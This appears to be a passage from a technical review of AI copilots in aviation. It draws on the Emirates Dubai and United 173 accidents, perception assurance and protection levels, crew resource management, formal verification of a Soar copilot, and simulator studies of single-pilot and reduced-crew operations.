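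| Speedbrakes, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing | Deployed if the wheels were below 5 feet, both main gears registered contact and the thrust levers were at idle | Started to deploy twice and retracted each time |
| Engine control | Changed from ground to flight status as the aircraft climbed above 5 feet | Raised the idle speed, but not to climb thrust |
| "Long landing" alert | Sounded if the aircraft was still airborne beyond a set distance | Sounded twice, after the right wheels had first touched |
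| Landing gear | Pilots raised it after calling a positive climb | Began to retract with the engines at idle |

The flight recorder does not capture the signal that inhibits the go-around switch, so the investigators inferred from the wheel data and Boeing's description of the logic that the right wheels touching down had triggered it.

### Why one assessment has to serve the whole flight

Tests like these can differ for good reasons. Speedbrakes that opened in flight would make the aircraft drop, so requiring ground contact on both sides is prudent. According to FAA guidance, an automatic go-around at or after touchdown is not "required or appropriate". As long as each test controls only one function, designers can set it separately and rely on the pilots to reconcile the results. The pilots at Dubai couldn't do this because they got no alert that the switch was inhibited.

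A system that integrates information about the aircraft must also reconcile the results itself. Whether to raise the gear depends on whether the aircraft can climb, which depends on thrust, which in this case depended on the wheels. If separate parts of the system assessed these conditions separately, one part could accept a climb instruction while another left the engines at idle. The human crew did this. The copilot read back the tower's instruction to climb to 4,000 feet and was setting that altitude as the aircraft began to sink.

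Rushby cites the crash as a reason the assessment a safety monitor relies on must be "unequivocal". That requirement is too strict if it means every function must use the same air-or-ground signal. The main wheels went through two cycles of contact in six seconds, so a single signal would have switched back and forth with them. The functions could keep their different thresholds if they all used one record of events and the system checked the combined result against what the crew was trying to do.

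### What an assessing copilot would have needed to know

After touchdown, it is normal for the go-around switch to be inhibited and the thrust levers to be at idle. These conditions became dangerous when the crew tried to climb. A copilot system would therefore have needed some evidence of the crew's intention, and the commander gave plenty by saying "go-around", pressing the switch, raising the nose and calling for less flap. The system would not have had to solve the harder problem of working out that the pilots believed they were still airborne.

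It could also have detected the problem by predicting how the autothrottle should respond, without knowing that the switch was inhibited. After a go-around command in the air, the autothrottle's displayed mode changes from idle to thrust, and the levers move from idle to go-around thrust in about five seconds. If neither change has begun after a second or two, something is wrong. The pilots selected the gear up roughly eight seconds after the commander pressed the switch. Boeing calculated that if thrust had increased at that point, the aircraft could still have climbed away, clearing the runway by 17 feet at its lowest point.

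AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Aug 3rd 2016* reproduces the Air Accident Investigation Sector's finding that the crew had "inaccurate situation awareness" of the aircraft's state. The aircraft made no overall assessment that could have corrected the crew. The investigators concluded that its systems could have detected the problem from the changes in configuration and the falling airspeed. The 777 already had configuration warnings for take-off and landing, and the investigators recommended adding one for a go-around with too little thrust.

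One extra warning might well have prevented this accident, so the accident alone is not a strong argument for a machine copilot. But the designers had not foreseen the need for that warning. A system that routinely compared a command's expected and actual results might have caught the problem without a specific rule for it.

### Assuring the model separately from the decisions

If a copilot system keeps one model of the aircraft and its surroundings, every decision depends on that model. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) propose splitting the safety argument into two parts. The first must show that the model represents the world well enough, and the second that the system's actions are safe if the model is right. Conventional software can check an action against safety rules, even if AI planned it, so most of the difficulty is in showing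 that the model is accurate enough.

The model only has to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the real world. It may include a hazard that does not exist, but it must not omit one that matters.

Most systems interpret each new set of sensor data and build the model from the results, whereas Jha and colleagues use the model to predict what each sensor should report next. The system then updates the model using the difference between the prediction and the reading, called the prediction error. A small error suggests that the model is accurate. A large one, called a "surprise", may mean that a sensor or its interpretation is wrong, the model is wrong, or something unexpected has happened. A second, slower level of reasoning determines the cause, then adjusts the sensors, revises the model or takes action in the world.

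The method extends the Kalman filter, a standard navigation tool that combines a predicted value with a measured one, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. Jha and colleagues use the same idea to estimate what an object is and what it intends to do.

Their main example of what goes wrong without such a model is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, its sensor systems classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never established that she was crossing in front of the car.

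With this split, engineers can build much of the safety argument by conventional means and use one measure, prediction error, to check the rest while the system is running. But the argument depends on large assumptions about perception. Suppose a vision system cannot see red cars. The model will contain no red cars and predict none, and the sensors will report none, so the prediction error will stay small until a collision. Jha and colleagues would look for such systematic errors before service by comparing the system's model with the simulated world that produced its images. They suggest that a few million simulated miles could give reasonable assurance. Simulation would not reveal an error caused by something the simulator fails to reproduce, such as an unusual reflection from a wet runway.

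They also assume that different kinds of sensor fail independently, which they call plausible, and that the slower reasoning can only make the model more cautious. The second assumption is true when the system adds a possible vehicle hidden behind a truck. It is less clearly true in another of their examples, where the system removes a possibility by deciding that a bicycle on a motorway must be a picture painted on a van.

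Caution is also harder to define for an aircraft than for a car, which can usually slow down for a hazard that may not exist. At Dubai, assuming the aircraft had landed would have favoured speedbrakes and braking, while assuming it was airborne would have favoured thrust. Neither assumption is always safe, so a "safely approximate" model may not be available when it is most needed. Jha and colleagues describe their paper as purely conceptual, with no case study, and it does not show how often the method would work.

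*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) extends the proposal by adding ambiguity and novelty to surprise as reasons for closer examination. Surprise alone can miss a novel image, because an image unlike anything in the training data can still be interpreted in a way that matches the model's prediction.

### When the system should report that it does not know

A neural network's confidence score is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Alves and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a single pixel made image classifiers mislabel 73.8% of the test images, with an average confidence of 98.7%. Engineers can calibrate a network so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But calibration on familiar cases does not show that the network will recognise an unfamiliar one.

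Calibration also cannot add a possibility that the model leaves out. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes this point about hazards that a model cannot represent. If a model of the Dubai landing contained only "landing" and "go-around with thrust", it could assign sensible confidence to each on ordinary flights and still be unable to represent a go-around at idle. The paper calls for separate checks on whether the observations are fresh, whether the model applies, and whether a backup is feasible. If the checks fail, the system should revise the model, seek more information, hand over the decision or decline to answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly warns against treating such models as "unquestionable ground truth".

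Satellite navigation already has a workable rule for deciding when a position estimate should not be used. The receiver calculates a protection level, a bound that the position error will exceed only with a specified, very small probability, even if there is an undetected fault. It compares this bound with the alert limit, the largest error that the current operation can tolerate. If the protection level is larger, the receiver marks its position as unavailable, and the crew navigates by other means. Because the alert limit depends on the operation, a protection level of 100 metres may be acceptable in cruise but too large for landing.

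Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt the method to a camera that helps an aircraft find its position on approach. A neural network locates known points on the runway, such as its four corners, in the image. Software then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best explain where those points appear. Four corners provide eight measurements, two for each corner, and position and orientation account for six unknowns:

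2 × 4 − 6 = 2

The two spare measurements allow a consistency check. If the corners fit the calculated position too badly, the software rejects the result. More points allow a stronger check. The dangerous case is a large error that passes, and designers have to keep its probability within a fixed budget:

P(position error > alert limit **and** misfit < rejection threshold)

Some errors will pass any such check. If the network misplaces all four corners as a real sideways movement of the aircraft would, the corners still fit together perfectly, but the calculated position is wrong. Bruvik and colleagues show that the protection level is infinite without assumptions about which faults can occur. Engineers therefore have to list the faults, estimate their probabilities, and set aside part of the risk budget for fault combinations they do not monitor. The bound is reliable only if that list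 is accurate, just as prediction error is useful only if perception has no systematic blind spot.

### What tests of vision-based landing have measured

A camera would give a copilot system useful independent evidence of the aircraft's position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes that vision-based landing needs no radio equipment on the ground and does not rely directly on satellites. Sensor fusion can combine the vision system's position estimate with those from radio and satellite navigation.

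*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combined a neural network with a consistency check of this kind and tested both on a dataset of runway images. The network was more accurate than the baseline designs, and its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, with sub-pixel precision.

A small error in pixels can be a large error in metres. A runway 45 metres wide might appear 30 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away. If the software judged distance from the width alone, an error of one pixel would shift its estimate by about 100 metres. From 1 kilometre, the runway would appear 90 pixels wide, and the same error would shift the estimate by about 11 metres. Using all the corners improves the estimate, but its accuracy still depends on distance, which Bruvik and colleagues include in their analysis along with the number of points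 and the noise in the image.

Landing is a favourable case for calibration. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* attributes its good results on landing images partly to the limited variety of views and to fewer objects hiding the runway points. A system calibrated in those conditions could be overconfident when the view is unusual.

Published results are not yet enough to estimate an error rate for use in flight. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which supplies datasets for this research, reports that some teams have validated their systems in realistic flight or simulator campaigns and that vision-only landing is technically feasible. But it finds that studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A safety assessment needs the number of dangerous errors per landing or flight hour in stated conditions,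 which accuracy on a set of images cannot provide.

Even a perfect landing camera could establish only part of the aircraft's state. At Dubai, it could have shown that the aircraft was within a few feet of the runway, but not that the go-around switch was inhibited.

### How uncertainty should reach the pilot

A confidence percentage is not much use to a pilot with eight seconds to act. If a system reported 70% confidence that thrust was increasing, the pilot would still have to decide how to handle the 30% chance that it wasn't. The satellite receiver's approach suits such moments better because it indicates only whether the function is available for the present task. A copilot system could add the consequence and the remedy, for example that the engines are at idle and the pilot must advance the levers by hand.

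US rules require a caution when an autothrottle disengages. They did not require one at Dubai, where the autothrottle stayed engaged but its go-around function became unavailable, so the pilots got no alert that they had lost the function they were relying on.

If every such change triggered an alert, pilots would get one on every normal landing, when the go-around switch becomes inhibited. The investigators agreed with Boeing that messages close to touchdown can distract pilots and lead to errors. The 777 suppresses new predictive windshear alerts below 50 feet for a similar reason. A system that assessed the whole situation could stay silent during a normal landing and alert the pilot only if they tried to go around.

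In cruise, the pilot has time for more detail. For the fuel imbalance, the system could show that a leak and a faulty gauge are both possible causes, how fast the imbalance is growing, and which reading would distinguish between them. This also prepares the pilot for an emergency. Alves and colleagues point out that there may not be time then to absorb an explanation that differs from the one the pilot already has in mind.

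## Sharing tasks: who flies, who checks and who decides

A correct assessment of the situation helps only if someone acts on it. In a crew, that depends on who does each task, who checks it and who decides. Airlines' current rules for dividing this work owe a lot to an accident in which the crew had all the information they needed.

### United 173

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump. Two of the three lights that confirm the gear is locked down did not come on. The crew circled at 5,000 feet to deal with the problem. About an hour later the engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

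The landing gear was down the whole time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) explains that a corroded part had let the right leg fall freely, which disabled a switch in the indicator circuit. Within about half an hour, the crew had finished the checks in their manual and United's maintenance staff had confirmed that there was nothing left to try. The captain kept circling so that the flight attendants could prepare the cabin, but gave them no deadline.

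The aircraft began to circle with 13,334 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute:

13,334 ÷ 220 ≈ 61 minutes

At about 17:49 the gauges showed 5,000 pounds of fuel, enough for 23 minutes. The captain planned to land at 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, but flying until then would use about 3,500. Nobody in the cockpit seems to have worked this out, although the flight engineer, the third member of the crew, warned that another fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". When the first officer (the copilot) reported that they were losing an engine, the captain asked why.

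The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to the crew's comments about it. It also faulted the other two crew members for either not understanding how serious the shortage was or not making it clear to him. The first officer had asked about fuel several times but didn't say outright that they should land until an engine had stopped. Apparently no one had the specific job of watching the fuel.

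### From Portland to crew resource management

The NTSB wanted assertiveness training for all airline crews. In 1981, United started the first comprehensive US course in what became crew resource management (CRM). The accident was one of several events that led to CRM. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* also credits the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, whose crew were busy with a landing gear light and did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* traces CRM to a 1979 NASA workshop, which grew out of research already under way.

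United based its course on management seminars, and some pilots dismissed early courses of this kind as "charm school". Later courses dealt more with the work of flying. The rules most relevant to an automated copilot are simple:

- One pilot is flying at every moment.
- The pilots hand over control aloud. One says "you have control", the other replies "I have control", and the first keeps flying until that reply comes.
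- Anyone who sees something wrong speaks up.
- The captain has the final say.

Having such rules in a manual is not enough. Six months before the accident, United's manual already told crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice.

### Performing, monitoring, authority and responsibility

People often use "in control" to mean any of four things. Performing a task means doing the work. Monitoring it means checking that the work is going as it should. Having authority over it means being able to decide without someone else's approval, which is close to EASA's definition of authority for people and AI systems. Being responsible for it means having to answer for the result.

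At Portland, the first officer was flying when the gear problem began. The flight engineer read the fuel gauges, but nobody was monitoring the fuel by comparing it with the time needed to land. As pilot in command under US rules, the captain was responsible for the flight and had the authority to end the circling. It would be odd to hold someone responsible for a flight without letting them decide how to conduct it.

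The landing gear itself shows how the four can separate. The first officer, as the pilot flying, asked for the gear, and the captain lowered it. The captain was senior but was carrying out the other pilot's instruction, and could have refused. "Gear down" means something different when the instruction goes to a person, a lever or an increasingly autonomous (IA) system:

| | Another pilot | The gear lever | An IA system |
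|---|---|---|---|
| **Performing** | Moves the lever | Releases the gear, which extends | Extends the gear and does any follow-up steps |
| **Monitoring** | Checks the speed first and the lights afterwards | None; a pilot has to read the lights | Can check speed and lights, but someone must also check the system |
| **Authority** | Can object or wait; the captain decides | None | Whatever its designers allow: to query the command, to refuse it, or to lower the gear unasked |
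| **Responsibility** | Each pilot for their own work, the captain for the flight | The pilots for using it, the maker for its design | The pilot and the maker, since nobody can hold the system to account |

Alves and colleagues point out that commands like this could become a ready-made set of instructions for an IA system, each starting a series of actions and checks. But pilots give these commands to colleagues they trust to be trained and capable. A pilot who says "gear down" at too high a speed expects the colleague to object. The pilot gets no objection when moving the gear lever, and has to know whether to expect one from an IA system.

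The system might also act first. EASA advises that a system able to lower the landing gear should notify the crew before doing so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. EASA leaves open whether the crew must acknowledge the message.

The last column of the table shows a problem that Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call an authority–responsibility mismatch (*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*). One party is authorised to act but another is responsible for the outcome, so the responsible party takes on the new task of monitoring the first. Their example is an automatic hover mode for aircraft that take off vertically, which might engage by itself below a certain speed or slow the aircraft to a chosen point. Automating the hover would relieve the pilot of some work, but some versions could leave the pilot less aware of what the aircraft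 was doing and so require frequent checks of the displays.

### Rules that software can check

Some crew rules are precise enough for software to check. Let *P* mean that the pilot has accepted control and *S* that the system has. The rule that exactly one of them is flying is then:

at every moment, (*P* and not *S*) or (*S* and not *P*)

Alves and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which at least one party must have accepted responsibility for flying. The stronger version also rules out two parties working the controls against each other.

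The rule is most likely to fail during a handover. If the pilot lets go as soon as they offer control, nobody is flying until the system accepts. If the system accepts but the pilot misses the reply, both may be flying. One solution is to keep a single record of who has control and change it in one step, when the receiver accepts. The party offering control keeps flying until then, and keeps control if the receiver never accepts. Engineers can use software to check whether the rule holds for every order in which the messages might arrive, including when some are late or lost.

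But this checks only what the record contains. A pilot who has accepted control may be looking at something else, as the crew of Eastern 401 were.

Other rules can take the same form. "Someone is assigned to watch the fuel" can be checked, and the crew at Portland would have failed the check. "The crew shuts off fuel to a burning engine before starting any less urgent task" can be checked too. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines crew who, in 2007, broke off their engine-fire checklist several times, for instance to talk to the flight attendants, and were late in shutting off the fuel. Software could detect such interruptions, but someone would first have to decide which tasks are less urgent, and the answer may differ from one emergency to another.

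Useful conversation is much harder to specify. At about 17:49, the first officer at Portland asked the captain what the fuel gauges showed. The captain answered "Five", and the first officer repeated it. This exchange would pass a formal check for a question, an answer and a confirmation, but the pilots didn't connect 5,000 pounds of fuel with 23 minutes. A rule that crews must state fuel in minutes might have helped that night, but no list of such rules will cover every conversation that matters.

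EASA notes that a restricted vocabulary with strict syntax reduces errors, but it is less flexible and may work badly when the meaning depends on context. If the system uses natural speech, EASA would expect it to monitor the pilot's next actions for signs of a misunderstanding, and to stay quiet while the pilot is talking to someone else.

Alves and colleagues conclude that productive dialogue between pilots and automation can be validated only through simulation, experiment and experience. Experience with human crews suggests this will be slow. Helmreich and colleagues explain that accident rates can't show whether CRM training works, because accidents are too rare and the courses too varied. Good teamwork in an assessed simulator session is also weak evidence, since crews may behave differently on ordinary flights. The most useful evidence came from observers on routine flights where the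 pilots' jobs were not at stake. Their observations showed that CRM training changed behaviour if it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Surveys several years later found that pilots' acceptance of some basic CRM ideas had declined, even with refreshers. A team of one pilot and one machine would need the same kind of observation, which can't begin until such teams are flying.

### AHMIIAS: proving properties of a pilot and a copilot agent

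The most detailed attempt to put crew rules into a copilot and check them comes from a NASA-funded project, Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). Collins Aerospace led the project with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes its main case study, which is set in urban air mobility (short passenger flights over cities). The simulated aircraft was an AW609, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

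They built the copilot in Soar, a software architecture for reasoning with if-then rules. It followed two practices from CRM: it waited for the pilot to acknowledge what it had reported, and the pilot had final authority. Besides helping with take-off and landing, it handled two kinds of trouble:

- Tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The copilot notices that GPS disagrees with a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, works out the position from those two, and tells the pilot. The pilot accepts or rejects its conclusion.
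- A damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot sees it and calls off the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS fault and proposes another landing site, with its reasons. The pilot accepts the site or asks for alternatives.

The researchers then did two separate sets of proofs. For the first, they modelled the pilot, the copilot and the sensors as components, each with stated requirements. They used software to prove that if every component meets its requirements, nine properties hold for the team. One is that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable. Another is that whenever the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, either the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable sensor to switch to one step earlier.

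The second set concerned the copilot itself. A translator converted its Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker (a program that searches a model's possible behaviour for violations of a property). The team ran 24 queries on the GPS scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. One result was that the copilot never switches sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

The work found real mistakes. The copilot missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing. A gap in one rule let the throttle setting go above its maximum. An incorrectly declared variable made properties pass that should have failed, which shows how much a proof depends on the translation.

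The proofs also show less than they seem to. One of the nine properties is that the pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors, which is easy to prove because the model already assumes that the pilot responds one step after every alert. The property about disagreement protects the pilot's authority, but if the pilot is wrong, the aircraft will keep using a bad position.

There was also a gap between the two sets of proofs. The team model requires the copilot to recommend only a reliable sensor, but the copilot as built didn't check whether the sensor was reliable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had developed the model and the copilot in parallel, and some requirements had no exact equivalent in the copilot's code. Their remedy was to map the requirements to the code systematically. The team proofs that rely on the sensor requirement don't apply to the copilot until it meets that requirement.

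The nuXmv proofs also assumed certain relationships between the inputs, taken from the simulator. Without those assumptions, the checker found cases where the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and others where a sensor fault cleared before the copilot had diagnosed it. Excluding the first kind seems fair, but a GPS fault could easily clear that quickly among tall buildings.

The 2021 study left out pilots who answer late or not at all, failures in the copilot's own hardware, and learning. Later work in the project examined component faults and let the copilot learn when a pilot wanted to hear about sensor errors. The learned preferences settled after about 35 trials, but the pilot was scripted and the result depended on the starting values. False alarms fell when the copilot could learn different preferences for different phases of flight. The project also proved that the system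 met its requirements with learning added.

### What NASA's four-year programme found

AHMIIAS was one of three projects in a NASA programme on non-traditional roles for people and machines. Neogi and colleagues reported on the whole programme in May 2025.

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University studied monitoring in a simulated day of drone deliveries, with five electric aircraft and 60 flights. One battery was degraded, and if nobody noticed, a drone would eventually leave without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information, when the checks took place, and how thorough they were. None of the arrangements detected the bad battery perfectly. Checking also took effort and required the members of the delivery team to share more information. When they were busy, they put checks off until it was too late.

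Something similar happened at Portland, and the same explanation fits both. The effects of delaying a task usually show at once, but nobody notices a skipped check if nothing is wrong. CRM deals with this by making monitoring an explicit duty, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of teams may need an equivalent. They also point out that the 1951 report usually cited to show that people are bad at monitoring found only that they are poor *passive* monitors. Part of the problem may therefore lie in the tasks and displays that designers give them.

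Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 101 examples of interaction between controllers, human or automatic, in aerospace systems. They looked for nine features of close collaboration, including shared authority, transfers of authority and changes in who belongs to the team. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these features than those already in use. The sample came mostly from research on teaming and may not be representative, but it suggests that designers are moving towards the arrangements that are hardest to analyse. The researchers extended a hazard analysis method to search for unsafe combinations of actions, such as gaps where nobody acts and overlaps where two parties do. Gaps and overlaps are the two ways to break the exactly-one rule, applied here to every task instead of only to flying.

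Neogi and colleagues, like Burian, warn against giving the pilot only the leftover tasks, and add that such a pilot may know too little to step in. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Nobody yet knows enough about how pilots handle such incidents to predict how a new division of tasks would affect their ability to do so.

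### Cooperation and collaboration in EASA's examples

EASA's 2024 concept paper shows how a regulator might apply these distinctions. It distinguishes cooperation from collaboration by whether the division of tasks can change during the flight.

EASA's example of cooperation is an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. The system receives the controller's clearance, plans a route, asks the pilot to approve it, and steers the aircraft along it while avoiding obstacles. The pilot can override the system at any point except when it reads the clearance back to the controller, which it does without asking the pilot first. EASA says this gives the system some authority and would fit the higher category, but still classes it as cooperation because that is the closest match overall.

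This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's advice that applicants choose the higher level when in doubt and classify a system by the highest level it reaches. The exception also matters in practice because the controller learns from a readback what the aircraft is about to do, and a pilot who disagrees with the readback has to correct it after the controller has heard it.

EASA found no convincing example of collaboration outside research, so it invented Proxima, a virtual copilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. In the scenario, the autopilot fails during the descent towards Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Proxima can take over navigation, the radio, the landing gear and other settings, and can manage failures. It also watches the aircraft and the pilot for signs of trouble. The human is therefore the pilot flying, and Proxima performs most of the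 pilot monitoring's tasks.

EASA classes its Proxima example as collaboration for three reasons. Proxima and the pilot share goals and tasks. Proxima can talk in natural language and make decisions that the pilot can oversee and override. It can also change its strategy and its share of the work as the situation develops. The pilot remains in command, much as in a two-pilot crew, but gives up some authority because Proxima can make certain decisions without approval. The example only describes abilities and has no design or test results behind it.

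The pilot could hand over the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask for a single check while busy talking to a controller. Each change needs as much care as handing over the controls. If the pilot says "take the radio" and Proxima doesn't register it, the controller's next call may go unanswered because the pilot and Proxima each leave it to the other.

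## What is lost when the second pilot is absent

A system like Proxima could take over tasks such as operating the radio and the landing gear, but a second pilot also protects the flight by catching the other's mistakes, taking on work when there is too much for one person, noticing if the other falls ill, and helping a startled colleague work out what is happening. Automation on the newest airliners already relieves a lone pilot of a good deal of work, but nobody has shown that a machine can match a human colleague at catching mistakes, noticing illness or helping a startled pilot.

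Much of the recent evidence comes from a study that EASA commissioned from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), with DLR as a subcontractor. The study, which ended in June 2025, mainly examined extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone in cruise while the other rests. It looked more briefly at single-pilot operations (SiPO), with one pilot for the whole flight.

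### Comparing one pilot with two

Under eMCO, both pilots are at the controls for take-off, climb, descent and landing. In cruise, one of them can leave the controls for up to 150 minutes, which includes the time needed to wake up properly and hear what has happened. The autopilot must be working, and the pilot flying calls the other back if there is a serious failure or too much to do.

Airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise while the other flies, a practice European guidance calls controlled rest. Under the eMCO concept, one pilot would fly alone for about three times as long.

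*Report on baseline risk framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) lists 26 situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine call to air traffic control to a fire. Each has a diagram that starts with an event, follows the crew's response, and ends with the possible outcomes. When a resting pilot returns to duty, for example, the outcome depends on whether the pilot waited until fully awake, whether the crew held a briefing, and whether they agreed who does what. These three yes-or-no factors give eight possible outcomes. In the worst, a groggy pilot resumes work without a briefing or an agreed set of tasks.

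Roelen planned to assign a probability to each step to calculate the risk of each outcome. But in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) compare the situations in words, so they do not estimate how much eMCO would change the accident rate.

It did include two simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*) and one in an A350 simulator (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*).

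| | A320 | A350 |
|---|---|---|
| **Crews** | 5 (10 pilots) | 9 (18 pilots) |
| **Pilot resting** | First officer | Captain |
| **Real sleep** | Yes, in the cockpit seat | No, the captain waited elsewhere in the building |
| **Events** | Destination airport closes, then an engine catches fire | In one flight a passenger falls ill; in another, two hydraulic systems fail |
| **Comparison** | 3 crews had the fire just after an interrupted rest, 2 well after a full one | Every crew flew both flights |
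| **Ordinary two-pilot flight for comparison** | None | None |

The sample is small partly because the subject is politically sensitive among pilots. Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews to make two visits each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who made one visit each.

### A closed airport and the value of a second opinion

The A350 with the sick passenger was off Portugal on its way to Buenos Aires. Lisbon was the obvious diversion airport until strong crosswinds closed it. One first officer, flying alone, missed the notice of the closure and headed for Lisbon. When the captain came back, the captain at first asked for radar guidance to Lisbon too. The two discovered the mistake only when they went through the decision together and the first officer explained what had happened so far. They went to Faro instead, which added a few minutes.

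Being alone was only part of the cause. In another crew, the captain had already returned but still missed the notice and at first chose Lisbon. A second pilot may miss an error, but having to explain a decision gives both pilots a chance to find it. Some of the lone pilots got part of this benefit by talking to themselves as they worked through the failure. Niedermeier and Buch suggest, apparently seriously, that a pilot could explain the problem to a rubber duck on top of the instrument panel.

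In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the choice. These changes do not necessarily mean that the first choices were errors. Two of the four crews changed to London, which was about an hour further away, although two hydraulic systems were out and a warning on the display said to land as soon as possible. Those crews had calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked, so the nearer runways looked too short. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had done this deliberately, and they leave open which choice was safer.

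Software could catch the Lisbon mistake fairly easily, since airport closures are published. Several pilots asked for a system that would check the weather and landing distance and then propose airports. One lone pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because the aircraft gave a second warning. A decision about whether to fly an extra hour to reach a longer runway is much harder to check, because there is no agreed answer.

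Zon and Roelen think aircraft systems could cross-check some predictable tasks but not every decision. For the rest, the lone pilot has to check their own work, and a person who has misunderstood the situation will probably misunderstand it again when checking. Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural solution that makes up for the missing colleague.

### Workload

Automation did best on workload. With the sick passenger, the nine pilots flying alone gave their mental workload a median rating of 3 out of 10. After the hydraulic failures the median was 7.9, but all nine carried out the aircraft's failure checklist correctly. The ratings ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme.

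Much of this result is due to the A350, which diagnosed the failures, displayed the steps in order, and kept its autopilot after losing both hydraulic systems. Several pilots thought the same failure would have been far harder to handle on an older Airbus or when flying by hand. The result is weak evidence of how pilots would handle a failure that the aircraft cannot diagnose, such as false position data that looks plausible.

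A lone pilot can also reduce the workload by calling for help early, but the pilots found this decision difficult. Four called the captain back after the first or second report about the passenger. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. First officers said they would be reluctant to wake a captain without a good reason, and some thought they would wait even longer on a real flight.

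In 2017, Bailey and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center published *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, which compared two-pilot, reduced-crew and single-pilot operation. Neither European experiment had crews fly the same events with both pilots on duty throughout. In the NASA study, eighteen US airline crews flew the FAA's Boeing 737-800 simulator. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and they rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in every arrangement. Because the study used an existing cockpit, it measured the effect of losing a colleague without any new automation to compensate.

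### Waking the other pilot

A resting pilot is only a partial substitute for one who is awake and watching. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, impairs thinking. Zon and Roelen found evidence in the scientific literature that it can last up to 35 minutes. It is hard to predict how badly it will affect a given pilot on a given day, and people tend to overestimate how well they have recovered.

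The A320 experiment tested this with an engine fire. In three crews, the resting first officer was woken because the destination had closed, and the fire started three minutes later. The researchers recorded sleep for only two of these three first officers, who had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. In the other two crews, the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

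| Average time from the fire warning | Just woken (3 crews) | Awake for an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

The urgent actions took about the same time in both groups. The gap in the last row comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider clearing the warning urgent.

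This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. In both groups, two pilots were awake and in their seats when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how one pilot copes with a fire while the other is asleep. The two pilots whose sleep was recorded had woken from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night would probably be worse. Fischer and colleagues also measured speed, which sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy. One of the three woken first officers felt unfit to act. The captain managed both jobs, including the cross-checks, but with more effort.

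The crews whose rest had ended early also said that it was hard to work as a crew again. The first officer was still waking up and had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain worked more slowly to give the first officer time, and wondered afterwards whether that had been safe.

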